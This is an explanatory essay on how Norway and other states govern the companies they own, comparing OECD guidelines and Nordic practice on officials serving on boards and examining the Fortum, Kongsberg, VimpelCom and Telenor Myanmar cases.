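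Politicians still influenced companies that had no officials on their boards. Aanstad and Ørstavik give the example of Norsk Hydro, which built up the world's largest producer of farmed Atlantic salmon. Small fish farmers along the coast lobbied against Hydro's expansion, and because the state was then the majority owner, politicians could influence the company's strategy on the farmers' behalf. Hydro gave up its plans to expand and sold the business to a Dutch firm at a large profit. Politicians then complained bitterly that it had let foreigners take over an important industry.

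In 2001 the state sold part of Statoil to private investors and listed the company on the stock exchange. Parliament also agreed to sell 21.5%, by value, of the state's directly owned oil and gas holdings to Statoil, Norsk Hydro and others, according to the budget papers of the oil ministry (Olje- og energidepartementet). Once Statoil had outside shareholders, the minister no longer made up the whole general meeting. Article 10 had worked as a private channel between a board and its only owner, which was now hard to reconcile with treating all shareholders equally. The state kept its majority but had to behave much more like an ordinary investor.

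### The first white paper

On 19 April 2002 the government of Kjell Magne Bondevik presented Norway's first white paper on ownership policy, Nærings- og handelsdepartementet's *Et mindre og bedre statlig eierskap* (2002) ("A smaller and better state ownership"). It quoted the coalition's complaint that the same ministry often both owned and regulated a company, which led to conflicts between the two roles. Forty years earlier Skjerdal had held both roles himself. Taking officials off boards had dealt with such conflicts for individuals, but a ministry could still own a company through one office and regulate it through another. The coalition wanted to separate the roles by bringing the state's holdings together.

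Parliament wanted more detail, so it asked for a committee to review how the state organised its ownership, and for models of "more professional exercise of state ownership", according to regjeringen.no's *Official Norwegian Report, NOU 2004:7 The State's Commercial Ownership*. The government appointed the committee that November. Later governments of different parties have kept the central principles of the 2002 paper, including separating the state's role as owner from its other roles.

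### Was the model designed?

According to the government's own history, several historians see today's extensive state ownership as the result of pragmatic choices in individual cases. The state took a large holding in Norsk Hydro after the Second World War, founded Statoil when oil was found, and acquired its banks because they failed. Aanstad and Ørstavik draw on work by Martin Byrkjeland and Ove Langeland, who argue that state ownership was never a goal in itself, even for the Labour Party. They also found that the state had begun to reduce its direct role in industry before the scandals of the 1960s, so Kings Bay was not the only cause of that change.

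In 1963 the Norwegian state had no consistent method of governing its companies. It owned every share in Kings Bay, and an official chaired the board. It owned no shares in Store Norske, the other Norwegian coal company on Svalbard, but had the right to two board seats in return for lending it money and guaranteeing its loans. This was the reverse of the general-meeting model, in which the state owns shares but has no officials on the board.

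The bar on officials and article 10 were both deliberate decisions, but each addressed a particular problem and neither was part of a larger plan. Much of the rest of the system came from company law. A 1998 government study, DFØ's *I godt selskap?* ("In good company?"), already described the general meeting as the state's main means of control in partly owned companies. The white paper four years later made these habits and rules official policy.

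## Do the OECD Guidelines and the other Nordic states also keep officials off boards?

The OECD Guidelines, the main international standard, allow civil servants to sit on the boards of state-owned companies, and so do Sweden, Denmark and Finland. They share much of the rest of the Norwegian model, including the principle that the board, not the minister, runs the company. But Norway's policy of having no representatives on any board puts it in a minority, and in 2022 Finland was moving in the opposite direction.

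The standard comes from the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States and all the Nordic countries. The OECD published its first guidelines on state-owned companies in 2005, three years after Norway's first white paper on ownership, and revised them in 2015 and May 2024. The current text is in the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024).

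### What the OECD asks of an owner

The OECD warns against both political interference and neglect by the state as owner. Interference blurs responsibilities and makes the company less efficient, while neglect gives insiders more room to serve themselves. In a private firm, the threat of a takeover or bankruptcy puts some pressure on bad managers, but a state-owned company may face neither. Staying out of the boardroom is therefore not enough for the OECD, which wants the state to be "an informed and active owner".

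Under guideline II.B, the state should define what it expects of a company, give it "full operational autonomy" to meet those expectations, and not intervene in its management. The state should change its expectations openly, and only if the company's mission has fundamentally changed. This gives the board some protection, because a minister who has published what she wants will find it harder to quietly add a new demand before an election.

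Under Guideline II.C, the state should respect the board's independence and communicate with it, typically through the chair. According to the OECD's annotations, officials should keep accurate records of their contacts with the company and stay out of operational decisions such as hiring, and the state should publish the kinds of decision on which it can give instructions. The annotations also recommend that, if a company has private shareholders, the general meeting approve any public-policy task that is not already public. Equinor's Marketing Instruction, which shareholders adopted by an open vote, fits this advice well.

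The OECD also expects the state to use its rights as a shareholder. Under Guideline II.F.1, the state should attend general meetings and vote, or at least explain why it did not. Under II.F.2, it should take an active part in nominating directors through a transparent, merit-based process. This process involves assessing the current board, identifying the skills it lacks, and publishing the candidates' backgrounds before the meeting.

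Norwegian practice matches nearly all of this, but fits less well on the removal of directors. The OECD wants directors to lose their seats only for good cause, and never because a new government has come in, whereas a Norwegian minister with a majority can lawfully replace a board before its term ends. Norway's practice of trying milder steps first probably meets the OECD's condition, but company law does not require a minister to take them.

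The Guidelines are not binding. The OECD recommends that governments "take due account" of them, accepts that different legal traditions call for different arrangements, and admits that countries still vary considerably in how far they follow them.

### A civil servant may serve, but a minister may not

Under Guideline VI.E, politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not serve on its board, and those who used to have such influence should wait a set period before joining. Civil servants may serve if the state nominates them on merit and conflict-of-interest rules apply to them.

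The annotation is stricter about people at the top of government, ruling out heads of state and government, ministers, state secretaries, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies, whatever their connection with the company. A backbench member of parliament with no say over the company's industry could still serve under the OECD's rule, but Norway's parliament has mostly ruled this out for its own members.

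The OECD attaches several conditions to an official's seat:

- She needs qualifications relevant to the business, and she carries the same legal liability as every other director (VI.C).
- She must not act as the representative of whoever appointed her, or take part in regulatory decisions about the company.
- The board needs enough independent directors to act as a counterweight to state representatives (VI.D). A serving official never counts as independent under the OECD's definition.
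- The state should avoid "an excessive number" of directors from its own administration. The OECD does not say how many that is.

Karl Skjerdal, who chaired Kings Bay, would have had trouble meeting these conditions because he had authority over the mine's inspector. The OECD also prefers an independent chair. But the ministry could have replaced him with a well-qualified official from a department with no role in mining. The OECD would accept that official, but Norway's current policy would not let her represent the state on the board.

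It is unclear what a state gains from an official who meets every condition. She cannot speak for the minister. The state should convey public policy to the company through its published expectations, not through her, and the ministry should respect the confidentiality of board discussions. The OECD adds that the state should get no more information than its shareholding entitles it to. On a strict reading, she is just a director who knows how government works. That knowledge could still be valuable in a company with a public-policy task, which few people from business may understand.

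The annotation can also be read more loosely, since it suggests that governments should write codes on how to handle information that these directors pass back. A government that reads it this way gets earlier warning of trouble, but unlike Norway, which keeps officials off boards, it has to decide what a director may tell her department and when the department may act on it.

### When does a stake make a company state-owned?

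All this advice applies only to state-owned enterprises, which the OECD defines as enterprises that carry on economic activity and that the state owns or controls. A direct majority stake is enough. With a smaller stake, the company counts only if the state holds a majority of the voting rights or has "an equivalent degree of control" from another source.

That other source might be a law, the articles of association or a shareholders' agreement. It might let the state appoint most of the directors or the chief executive, or veto matters important enough to give the state decisive influence. Genuine regulation does not normally count as control. The OECD also does not normally count a company as state-owned if the state holds it for a limited, well-defined period after a bankruptcy.

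On this test, Kongsberg Gruppen is a state-owned enterprise because the Norwegian state has 50.004% of the votes. DNB is harder to classify because the state, with 34%, can elect a board alone only if many other shareholders don't vote. If that happened regularly, one could argue that the state controlled the bank in practice. The OECD leaves such questions to be settled case by case.

The same test gives different answers for three stakes that a government might take in a frontier AI developer.

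If the government held 5% of the shares with no special rights, the developer would not be state-owned, because a shareholder with one vote in twenty cannot choose the directors or the chief executive. The government might have a great deal of power over the company through regulation, such as export controls or safety rules, but that would not make the company state-owned. A large defence contract would matter only in the exceptional case where it gave the government decisive influence over the company's decisions.

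A government with a 5% stake might still control a company if it holds a special share, which carries a veto or another named right regardless of its size. Whether it does depends on how much power the right confers. A veto on moving the headquarters abroad would probably not amount to control, since the board could still decide almost everything else. The right to appoint most of the board would, even though private investors owned 95% of the company. A veto on releasing new models falls between these two cases. It covers a single type of decision, but a developer that cannot release its main product without the government's consent is arguably under the government's decisive influence.

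If the government owned 51% of the developer, the developer would be state-owned. This would probably be true even if the founders' shares carried enough extra votes to outvote the government, because the OECD treats direct majority ownership as sufficient.

The classification also means that a government with a 51% stake should keep its role as owner separate from its role as regulator of AI. It should not give the company energy, land or access to data on better terms than private competitors get. That would rule out some of the most obvious ways for a government to help an AI developer it owned.

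The OECD wrote these recommendations, and its rule against politicians on boards, for companies that a state can dominate, so none of them would apply to a plain 5% stake. If the government negotiated one of nine board seats along with its 5%, it would still be far from control, and it could give the seat to a serving minister without departing from the Guidelines.

### How many countries allow officials on boards?

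Most do. An annex to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) shows who may serve in about 50 jurisdictions:

| Who may serve | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Career civil servants | 32 |
| Elected politicians | 12 |
| No serving official or politician | 14 |

In the last group, ten jurisdictions, including Italy, Poland and Portugal, report a general ban. The other four, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, list only former politicians as eligible. Norway's position is therefore unusual but not unique. The United States, Sweden and Germany are at the other end and allow career civil servants, political appointees, elected politicians and former politicians.

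These counts are approximate. France is one of the ten with a general ban, yet its entry on choosing chief executives refers to the state voting through "its representative on the board". Norway's entry seems to describe its policy rather than its formal ban on officials, which is narrower.

The OECD notes that several countries do not ban politicians from boards but seldom appoint them. Others impose conditions, such as Latvia, which requires civil servants and ministerial officials to have had no involvement with a political party for 24 months before they join a board. In 15 of 48 jurisdictions, boards must have a minimum number of independent members, which limits the influence of any officials who serve on them.

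In some countries, the government communicates with a company through the official on its board. Germany's main contact is the board member it has appointed. The United Kingdom uses the chair, the chief executive and a "government shareholder director". Norway has no such director, so it has to rely on its quarterly meetings with the chair for information.

A ban on officials does not by itself make a board independent. South Korea reports that serving officials and politicians may not join a board, but the country's president has the final say on who becomes chief executive at its large state companies. A government that can choose the chief executive has less need of a board seat. About 60% of jurisdictions expect the board to appoint the chief executive, as the OECD recommends.

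### Norway's neighbours

In all four Nordic countries below, the board chooses the chief executive and the chair is the main point of contact. The countries differ on who may sit on the board. Iceland gave the OECD too little information for a comparison.

| Country | Who may sit on the board | The state's part in choosing the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Former politicians only | None; the board does not consult it |
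| Sweden | Civil servants, political appointees, elected and former politicians | The board informs it |
| Denmark | Civil servants and elected politicians | None; the board appoints and dismisses |
| Finland | Civil servants without a conflict of interest; politicians are not typical | None; the board appoints and sets the pay |

In 2022–23 the OECD and the European Commission graded countries' practices against a common benchmark. Norway, Sweden and Finland got the top grade for how they nominate directors, and Denmark got the second-best. All four got the second-best grade for safeguards against conflicts of interest, even though Norway is stricter than the others about officials serving on boards. That grade means their rules met the standard for listed companies or a selected group of companies, but not for every large state company.

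Sweden has the most permissive rules of the four, but its government also acts through the general meeting, much as Norway's does. At the April 2022 annual meeting of Vattenfall, the state's energy company, a senior adviser from the enterprise ministry cast the state's vote. The meeting elected a new chair and approved a dividend of SEK 23.4 billion (Vattenfall, 2022). A state secretary, one rank below a minister, also gave a speech. At the next year's meeting, a deputy director from the finance ministry cast the only vote, on behalf of the state. That meeting elected three new directors and set the dividend at SEK 4 billion (Vattenfall, 2023).

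Swedish law would also let the government elect that deputy director to Vattenfall's board. The OECD's data cover only what the law permits, not how often ministries put officials on boards. Still, a Swedish minister can put one of her own staff on a board without changing any rule, while a Norwegian minister would have to abandon a policy that governments of different parties have kept.

Denmark allows civil servants and elected politicians on boards, but not political appointees from ministries. This is slightly odd, given that the OECD worries most about politicians with influence over the company. Denmark partly addresses this concern by requiring a minimum number of independent directors. It and Finland got the top grade for this requirement, while Norway and Sweden got the second-best. Officials on a Danish board should therefore serve alongside directors who are independent of the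 government.

Denmark's policy is harder to determine than those of the other three. Norway, Sweden and Finland are among the 26 jurisdictions that the OECD lists as having an overall ownership policy, and among the nine that review theirs regularly. Denmark is on neither the OECD's list of countries with a policy nor its list of those without one.

### Finland moves its officials onto boards

Finland manages its most important commercial holdings from the Ownership Steering Department, which it placed in the Prime Minister's Office to keep ownership apart from regulation and sector policy. This helps limit conflicts of interest, because the officials who work on ownership do not also write the rules for electricity or air travel. Norway's industry ministry did not have this separation in 1962.

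Each Finnish government issues its own ownership policy. The current one, "Sustainable growth through State Ownership", dates from 2024, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ownership steering data bank*.

Under Sanna Marin, prime minister in 2022, the Finnish state began to seat department officials on the boards of large listed companies. The best-known case is Fortum, an energy company that produces about a third of Finland's electricity. The state owns a majority of its shares, and private investors trade the rest in Helsinki.

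On 26 January 2022, Fortum (2022) announced that its nomination board had proposed Kimmo Viertola, the head of the Ownership Steering Department, as a director. The nomination board is a committee of the largest shareholders' representatives, similar to a Norwegian nomination committee. Viertola had chaired it until two days earlier, and Maija Strandberg, a colleague from his department, replaced him. He took no part in its decision on the candidates. The announcement described every candidate except Viertola as independent of the company's large shareholders.

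According to Strandberg, the state's reasons were that Fortum was of strategic interest to it and was in the middle of a major change of strategy. She believed that "active board work enables the state to better support the company", and said that the state had had good experience of influencing board work at Finnair, the steelmaker SSAB and the drinks company Anora. Norway would regard such influence as the main thing to avoid.

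The shareholders elected Viertola in March. The result was hardly in doubt, because the state had agreed the year before to support any unanimous proposal from a nomination board. The state gave up little by agreeing to this, since its own representative on the board could always prevent unanimity.

### The losses at Uniper

Viertola joined the board just before the worst crisis in Fortum's history. Fortum had bought a stake in Uniper, a German energy company, and later increased it. Uniper had signed long-term contracts to supply customers with gas, relying on deliveries from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries, Uniper had to buy gas at very high prices and sell it at the much lower prices in its contracts.

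By the summer, Uniper was close to insolvency. Fortum, Uniper and the German government began intensive talks in early July, and on 21 September they agreed that Germany would take the company over. The Finnish parliament debated the deal the next day. The record of that debate, Eduskunta's *Suullinen kysymys valtion omistajaohjauspolitiikasta* (2022), gives the main figures. Fortum wrote off almost €6 billion, the price it had paid for its Uniper shares minus the dividends it had received. Under the deal, Fortum got back the €4 billion it had lent Uniper and was released from guarantees for another €4 billion. Tytti Tuppurainen, the minister responsible for state ownership, said that Fortum could absorb the loss and that parliament would not have to put in new capital.

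A member of parliament asked how the government would prevent anything similar. Tuppurainen answered that no minister could turn a company's losses into profits, but that the state could manage risk by being present where companies make their strategic decisions. She said she had personally made sure that officials sat on the boards of SSAB, Finnair and, since the spring, Fortum. The oil refiner Neste would be next.

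Finland proposed putting an official, Viertola, on Fortum's board a month before the invasion of Ukraine, so the Uniper losses were not the reason. The state said the appointment would support a change of strategy. Tuppurainen presented the seat as a way to manage risk only after the losses.

The dates also make Fortum a poor test of whether board seats work. Viertola was not on the board when Fortum bought Uniper, increased its stake, or agreed to €8 billion in loans and guarantees for Uniper around the turn of the year. The losses grew while he was a director, but by then the contracts were binding and only Germany could have suspended them. An official who had joined five years earlier might have questioned the reliance on Russian gas, but might equally have shared the common view at the time that the supply was safe.

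The state also had access to the talks apart from the board seat. In a written answer to parliament, the government said that the state had spoken almost daily with Fortum's board, senior managers and negotiators, and that its representative had attended some of the negotiations (Eduskunta). A company in that much trouble has good reason to keep its majority owner informed, whether or not one of the owner's officials is on the board.

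The seat did not protect the minister from criticism. One opposition member called on Tuppurainen to resign together with Fortum's management. Another, Sanni Grahn-Laasonen, put most of the blame on the company's managers and board, which by then included the head of Tuppurainen's department. Marin said the government had full confidence in her minister, and Tuppurainen stayed. But Tuppurainen could not easily argue that the board alone was responsible, much as Norway's prime minister could not after the Kings Bay explosion.

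### After Uniper

Finland at first kept an official on Fortum's board. In April 2023 the company's shareholders elected Strandberg to the board, and Viertola left. Strandberg joined the audit and risk committee, a natural place for the state's representative because the state had just lost billions. According to Fortum's *Board committees 2023 and change in composition of Shareholders' Nomination Board* (2023), another official from her department, Minna Pajumaa, took over the state's place on the nomination board, which helps decide who sits on the company's board.

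Two months later, Finland's national audit office (VTV) published *Valtion strategisen intressin yhtiöt* (2023), a report on risk management in companies of strategic interest. It describes the official on the board as one of several means by which the department tries to get enough information. The others include auditors' reports, talks with the chair and managers, and a review of the company's risks at the general meeting. A state can use all the others listed without having an official on the board. The report gives a franker account of the seat's purpose than Strandberg had, and using the seat to get information is hard to reconcile with the OECD's advice to place strict limits on what leaves the boardroom.

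Strandberg was no longer a director after March 2024, and the board that Fortum (2026) announced after its latest annual meeting includes neither her nor Viertola. She left in the same year as the new ownership policy, but that alone does not prove that the policy caused her departure or that Finland has ended the practice at other companies.

Strandberg now heads the Ownership Steering Department and chairs Fortum's nomination board for 2026–27. The other two members are the chief executives of Ilmarinen and Varma, pension insurers that are Fortum's next-largest shareholders. The chair of Fortum's board of directors attends as an expert without a vote. The state now influences the board of directors through the nomination board and the general meeting, much as at Equinor, where a ministry employee helps choose the directors but does not serve on the board.

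## How has the Norwegian model performed when a company went wrong?

The Norwegian government learned important facts late in three well-known scandals involving state-owned companies: Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk's sales to the Soviet Union, the bribery at VimpelCom (a mobile company in which Telenor was a large shareholder), and Telenor's exit from Myanmar. An official on the board might have shortened the delay, but by less than one might expect, because the directors often didn't know the facts either. People remember these cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often the general-meeting model works.

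### Kongsberg and the Soviet shipyard

Kongsberg is the closest Norwegian precedent for a leak of sensitive technology, which a government might also fear at a frontier AI developer. The company made weapons, but its Data Division made numerical control units, the computers that steer machine tools. In 1979 a Soviet trading agency began looking for milling machines that could shape ships' propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, agreed to supply four for $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could handle a propeller 11 metres across. The buyers wanted Kongsberg to make the control units and wanted both companies to deliver better equipment than Western export rules allowed, as Wicken recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988).

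The rules came from COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the communist bloc. In 1982–83 they permitted control units that could move a machine along two axes at once. Kongsberg's export papers described units of this kind, but the ones it delivered could control nine axes. The company signed the contract, worth about $2 million, in April 1981, and the machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. American politicians later complained that the machines had enabled the Soviet Union to make quieter propellers for its submarines.

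Nobody seems to have got rich from the deal. The Data Division had hardly ever made a profit and was under threat of closure. A Norwegian prosecutor said in 1987 that the contract was meant to save it, but around the end of 1984 Kongsberg decided to close the division anyway.

Customs officers in Norway and Japan could not inspect such machines properly, so they relied on the companies' paperwork. The sale came to light because a Japanese trading firm dismissed its Moscow representative, who wrote to COCOM in December 1985. American officials told the Norwegian government in late January 1987, almost six years after Kongsberg had signed the contract. Norwegian officials took the news calmly because the US government often complained about its allies' exports. They became more concerned by the summer, when most of the US Congress wanted to punish both companies and both countries.

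The police then looked at 141 control units that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, and reported in October 1987 that 112 of the sales broke the rules. Wicken thinks this figure makes the company look worse than it was. Kongsberg sold 32 of the units before COCOM had made clear whether its rules covered them, and many others were three-axis units, which governments commonly allowed companies to export. By his count, 17 units, including the four sold through Toshiba, gave Soviet industry something the rules were really meant to keep from it.

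The state had plenty of formal power over Kongsberg, since the industry ministry owned it and the trade ministry decided on its export licences. But Wicken concludes that the industry ministry lacked the means or the strength to control the company, which had become a political actor in its own right. The defence ministry's procurement directorate had already complained in the early 1960s that the military companies tended to control it and even give it orders.

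For a time, Kongsberg's board included people central to the state. After a change of leadership in 1955, its chair was Fredrik Møller of the state's defence research institute, and its deputy chair was Jens Christian Hauge, a former defence minister. Wicken describes Hauge as the real driving force. With a few allies, the two men used the company and the institute to pursue what he calls their "private" industrial policy. Their seats gave Kongsberg at least as much influence in government as they gave the government over Kongsberg.

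It is less clear who the directors were when the company signed the Toshiba contract. Parliament had restricted officials' board service about ten years earlier, so nobody from the industry ministry should have been on the board.

An official on the board would have seen that the Data Division was losing money and that its prospects depended heavily on the Soviet market. She might well have asked who checked the export papers. But the man who signed them ran a sales department inside the division, and the police found that his superior at the time did not know they were false. Wicken suspects that the division's managers may have known about the clearest breaches, but they had no reason to tell the board. A director could have discovered the truth only by insisting on an audit of a department that appeared to be one of the division's few successes.

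An official in the trade ministry was better placed to notice a problem. From 1977, Kongsberg's applications referred to a list of its products without stating how many axes each unit could control, and the ministry could have asked. Asking would not have stopped a salesman who was willing to lie, but it would probably have caught many of the three-axis sales, which some employees said they had believed were legal. Norwegian law was also weak, because it made it a crime to give the ministry false information but not to break the COCOM rules.

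State ownership did not make Kongsberg unusual in this respect. In just over two years starting in 1982, American authorities uncovered 2,851 attempts to export advanced technology illegally from the United States.

### The warning about VimpelCom

On 18 February 2016 VimpelCom, in which Telenor had been an investor since 1998, admitted breaking anti-corruption rules in its business in Uzbekistan and agreed to pay American and Dutch authorities $795 million. The figure comes from the minister's letter to parliament, *Telenor sin redegjørelse om avtalen VimpelCom har inngått* (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet [Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries], 2016).

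Total Telecom's *Telenor execs resign as weaknesses in Vimpelcom case come to light* reports that a Telenor employee working at VimpelCom told Telenor executives in 2011 that he or she was worried about corruption. A review by the law firm Deloitte traced how slowly the warning was passed upwards.

| Who | When they learned of the employee's concerns |
|---|---|
| Executives at Telenor | 2011 |
| Jon Fredrik Baksaas, chief executive | March 2014 |
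| Telenor's board | Later in 2014 |
| The ministry | October 2015 |

Parliament began asking questions before the ministry knew. Reporters at the newspaper Klassekampen had been investigating the Uzbek licences, and in November 2014 parliament's scrutiny committee wrote to the trade and industry minister, Monica Mæland. The committee opened a formal case on 4 December, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om sak om Telenors håndtering i VimpelCom-saken* (2015).

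At a hearing on 14 January 2015, the committee questioned Mæland, her predecessor Trond Giske, Baksaas and Telenor's chair, Svein Aaser. By then, police in several countries were investigating VimpelCom. Mæland (2015), in *Innledende innlegg næringsminister Monica Mæland*, called the matter very serious but said nobody had yet concluded that anyone had broken the law. Baksaas had known about the employee's warning for ten months and the board had also heard of it, but the minister responsible for the state's shares had not.

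Mæland said she could not force Baksaas and Aaser to give her more details, according to newsinenglish.no, an Oslo news site. Telenor's leaders said they had a duty of confidentiality, even towards the minister and parliament. Klassekampen's *Telelisense fra diktatordatter* ("Telecom licence from a dictator's daughter"), the reporters' account of their work, disputes that the police investigations prevented Telenor's leaders from answering. The equal-information rule gave Telenor some justification for withholding details, but a bribery investigation already before parliament seems like a good case for an exception.

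In October 2015 Aaser and Telenor's new chief executive, Sigve Brekke, revealed that the company's leaders had not shared everything they knew. Mæland declared that she lacked confidence in Aaser, and he resigned. The newsinenglish.no headline *Government fires Telenor chairman* is true in substance but not in law. Because Telenor has a corporate assembly, Mæland could not have voted its chair out at a general meeting, but she did not need to. In Telenor's announcement, Aaser said only that he and the ministry "have had different views on the handling of the VimpelCom issue".

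Executives left after the Deloitte review, and Telenor promised closer monitoring of its subsidiaries and a hotline for staff to reach someone outside the company. Parliament reopened its case. At a hearing on 27 May 2016, Baksaas admitted that neither he nor Aaser had fully informed the minister, newsinenglish.no reported.

An official on Telenor's board could not have acted on the warning before 2014, because it had not reached the board. She would then have learned of it roughly a year before Mæland did. She might not have been free to pass the information on, but she could have pressed the other directors to tell the ministry, or to start a review in 2014 like the one Deloitte carried out later. The January hearing would also have been very uncomfortable for the minister, who would either have been unaware of something her own official knew, or have known it and had to decide what to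 tell parliament.

The VimpelCom case also tests the value of board seats, because Telenor, as a large shareholder, had its own people on VimpelCom's board. Newsinenglish.no names seven who served at various times between 2007 and 2015. Baksaas himself was a member until he stepped down during the scandal. Telenor was thus in the position of a state that puts officials on the board of a company it partly owns. The bribery still went ahead, and the recorded warning of 2011 came from an employee. This does not mean that the seven knew anything or neglected their duty, since people who pay bribes usually hide them from the board. But the case is a reason not to expect nominated directors to do much against deliberate concealment.

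### Telenor leaves Myanmar

Telenor won a 15-year mobile licence in Myanmar in 2013, when the country was moving towards democracy, and started business there the next year. Norway's telecoms regulator helped Myanmar develop its rules, and top Norwegian officials backed the company's venture, according to newsinenglish.no (2026).

On 1 February 2021 the army seized power in Myanmar. Within two weeks it had ordered mobile companies to shut down the data network and had stopped Telenor from publishing the orders it received. Telenor later said that soldiers with machine guns had come to its offices and threatened employees' lives. Its subsidiary Telenor Myanmar, which had 742 employees at the time, repeatedly gave the regime historical data on customers' phone use. The people affected included hundreds of opponents of the regime and others at risk of arrest, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fakta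 om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*.

Telenor refused to switch on surveillance equipment that would have let the army monitor customers in real time, and concluded that it could not stay in the country if it kept refusing. In July 2021 it announced that it would sell the whole subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese company. Campaigners feared that the army would end up with the customer records. Their fear grew in March 2022, when the authorities approved the sale on condition that M1 gave 80% of the business to a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu. Ranking Digital Rights, in *Telenor ASA* (2026), describes the new operator as a conglomerate linked to the military. Telenor says that it took no part in M1's talks with the partner and that outside consultants had found no sanctions against Shwe Byain Phyu. The United States later imposed sanctions on the company.

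#### What the ministry knew

The ministry (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet) gave its fullest account in two letters to the scrutiny committee, *Spørsmål fra Kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (November 2025) and *Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (January 2026). Both rely on the ministry's own summaries of its meetings, which are not complete minutes.

The ministry raised Myanmar at every quarterly meeting with Telenor in 2013 and 2014, asking about risk, human rights, land rights and the authorities' access to the network. Later it asked about corruption and the treatment of ethnic minorities. But it never saw the company's risk assessments, because it does not ask for such documents as a shareholder. The ministry and Telenor did not discuss the risk of a coup when they met in November and December 2020, just before it happened.

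Between the coup and the sale, the ministry had dozens of meetings and other contacts with Telenor about Myanmar. The company explained early on that it would have to obey the regime's orders and could not comment on them. In June 2021 the ministry asked whether Telenor could delete the customer data. The Danish news site Danwatch reported on 5 July that the regime was forcing Telenor Myanmar to share addresses and call histories. In February 2022, a year after the coup and about a month before the sale went through, Telenor itself told the ministry in general terms that the subsidiary had complied with orders to hand over data.

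The ministry therefore had good reason to suspect what was happening by the summer of 2021, but the company did not confirm it until the following winter. The ministry had even less access to decisions about individual customers. Telenor Myanmar made those locally, and Telenor said that Myanmar's secrecy law made it a crime to share them.

#### "Neither approve nor disapprove"

The committee asked whether the minister, as owner, had approved the handover of data. Cecilie Myrseth, who took over the post in 2024, answered that it was not the ministry's role to approve or disapprove the choices of Telenor's board and managers. When the committee asked what "demands" the state had made, she corrected the word to "expectations".

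Myrseth was more specific about why the state gave no instruction. Telenor believed that its employees could face terrible reprisals if they deleted data or defied the army. In her view, a state order to do so would have broken company law and the state's own principles, and could have made the state legally responsible for what happened to the employees.

The argument about liability is strong, but the one about company law is weaker because the state had the votes to pass an instruction, though the directors might have been entitled to refuse one that endangered their staff. A practical obstacle was that a listed company's shareholders vote publicly, so the generals in Myanmar would have learned of a resolution to delete the data before anyone could carry it out.

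An official on the board would not have had that problem. She and the other directors could have discussed in private whether to delete data, close down or leave quickly, and she could have asked for the risk assessments that the ministry never saw. Before 2021, she could also have asked for a plan for leaving the country and checked whether it covered customer data. A director could probably have made the most difference then, since Telenor might still have had time to keep less data or store it elsewhere.

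After the coup, she would have had one vote as Telenor chose between bad options: staying, selling, closing down or leaving quickly. Its licence would have required it to keep operating for another 12 months before closing. She might have agreed with the sale, and the minister would then have found it much harder to call it the company's decision.

#### Complaints, lawsuits and a police raid

The dispute has grown since Telenor left. In July 2021 the Dutch research group SOMO complained on behalf of 474 civil-society organisations to Norway's OECD contact point, which handles complaints about responsible business conduct. The contact point published its final statement in late 2025. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of the statement's conclusions but welcomed the finding that the junta was mainly responsible for the abuses.

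SOMO and several Myanmar organisations had by then warned Telenor of a claim for damages. Telenor replied that there was no factual or legal basis for holding it liable for what the junta did. By September 2026 a civil case involving more than a thousand customers was about to reach court (Fossen, 2026, *Telenor og norske myndigheter hånd i hånd til Myanmar*).

On 15 September 2026 police searched Telenor's headquarters outside Oslo. The national criminal investigation service, Kripos, had made the company a formal suspect for complicity in crimes against humanity because of the data its subsidiary gave the regime between the coup and the sale. The security service, PST, suspects Telenor of breaking sanctions law by including the surveillance equipment in the sale without permission from the foreign ministry. *Telenor siktet for mulig medvirkning til forbrytelse mot menneskeheten* (Røst,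 2026) reports both investigations. A formal suspicion is not an indictment or a conviction. Telenor has promised to cooperate fully and says the coup put it in an impossible situation, according to B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026).

Parliament has struggled to find out what the ministry and the company told each other. The government refused to give the scrutiny committee the documents from the owner dialogue, arguing that companies would stop speaking openly if they expected a committee to read the record. It offered written answers and a confidential summary instead. The committee opened a formal case in December 2025 and in April 2026 asked the Auditor General to investigate. After the police raid, the opposition leader Sylvi Listhaug again demanded full access, Digi.no reported in *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse*.

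Myrseth defended the refusal by pointing out that large long-term private shareholders, unlike the state, have people on companies' boards. She meant that confidential contact between a company and its main owners is normal. But her comparison also shows that the state lacks the second source of information a private investor gets from having a director on the board. Parliament is further removed, since it gets only what the ministry chooses to pass on.

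### Failures of information and failures of authority

A state can fail as an owner because it does not know what is happening, or because it knows but cannot act. A board seat mainly helps with the first problem, and only when the information has reached the board.

The failure in the VimpelCom case was almost entirely one of information. Mæland had enough authority, since the chair was gone within a month of her finding out. But the warning took about four years to reach her, and for most of that time it stayed with executives below the chief executive. A state director could have shortened only the last part of the delay, by about a year. An independent hotline in 2011 might have shortened the delay by much more.

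The facts were even better hidden at Kongsberg. As with the cost estimates at Mongstad, the board could pass on only what managers told it, and the people who knew about the nine-axis units had falsified the paperwork. The ministry also had little authority in practice, even though the state owned the company. But a board seat would not necessarily have solved this, because well-connected directors on the 1950s board had helped to make Kongsberg so independent.

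Myanmar is the hardest case to classify. The ministry lacked the risk assessments and learned of the data handovers late, and a state official on the board could have helped with both. But the ministry had asked about deleting the data well before the sale and accepted the company's answer. More information might not have changed that, because the state believed it had no right to decide. A board seat would have let it argue in private and cast one vote, but not control the decision. An official who joined only after the coup would have arrived too late for the good options, as Finland's did at Fortum.

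In both cases involving exports of sensitive technology, the state had stronger powers as a regulator than as an owner. Kongsberg needed an export licence from the trade ministry, which could have checked how many axes the machines had. If PST is right, Telenor needed the foreign ministry's permission to sell the surveillance equipment and never got it. The foreign ministry reported Telenor to the police, while the ministry that managed the state's shares maintained that the sale had been a matter for the board.

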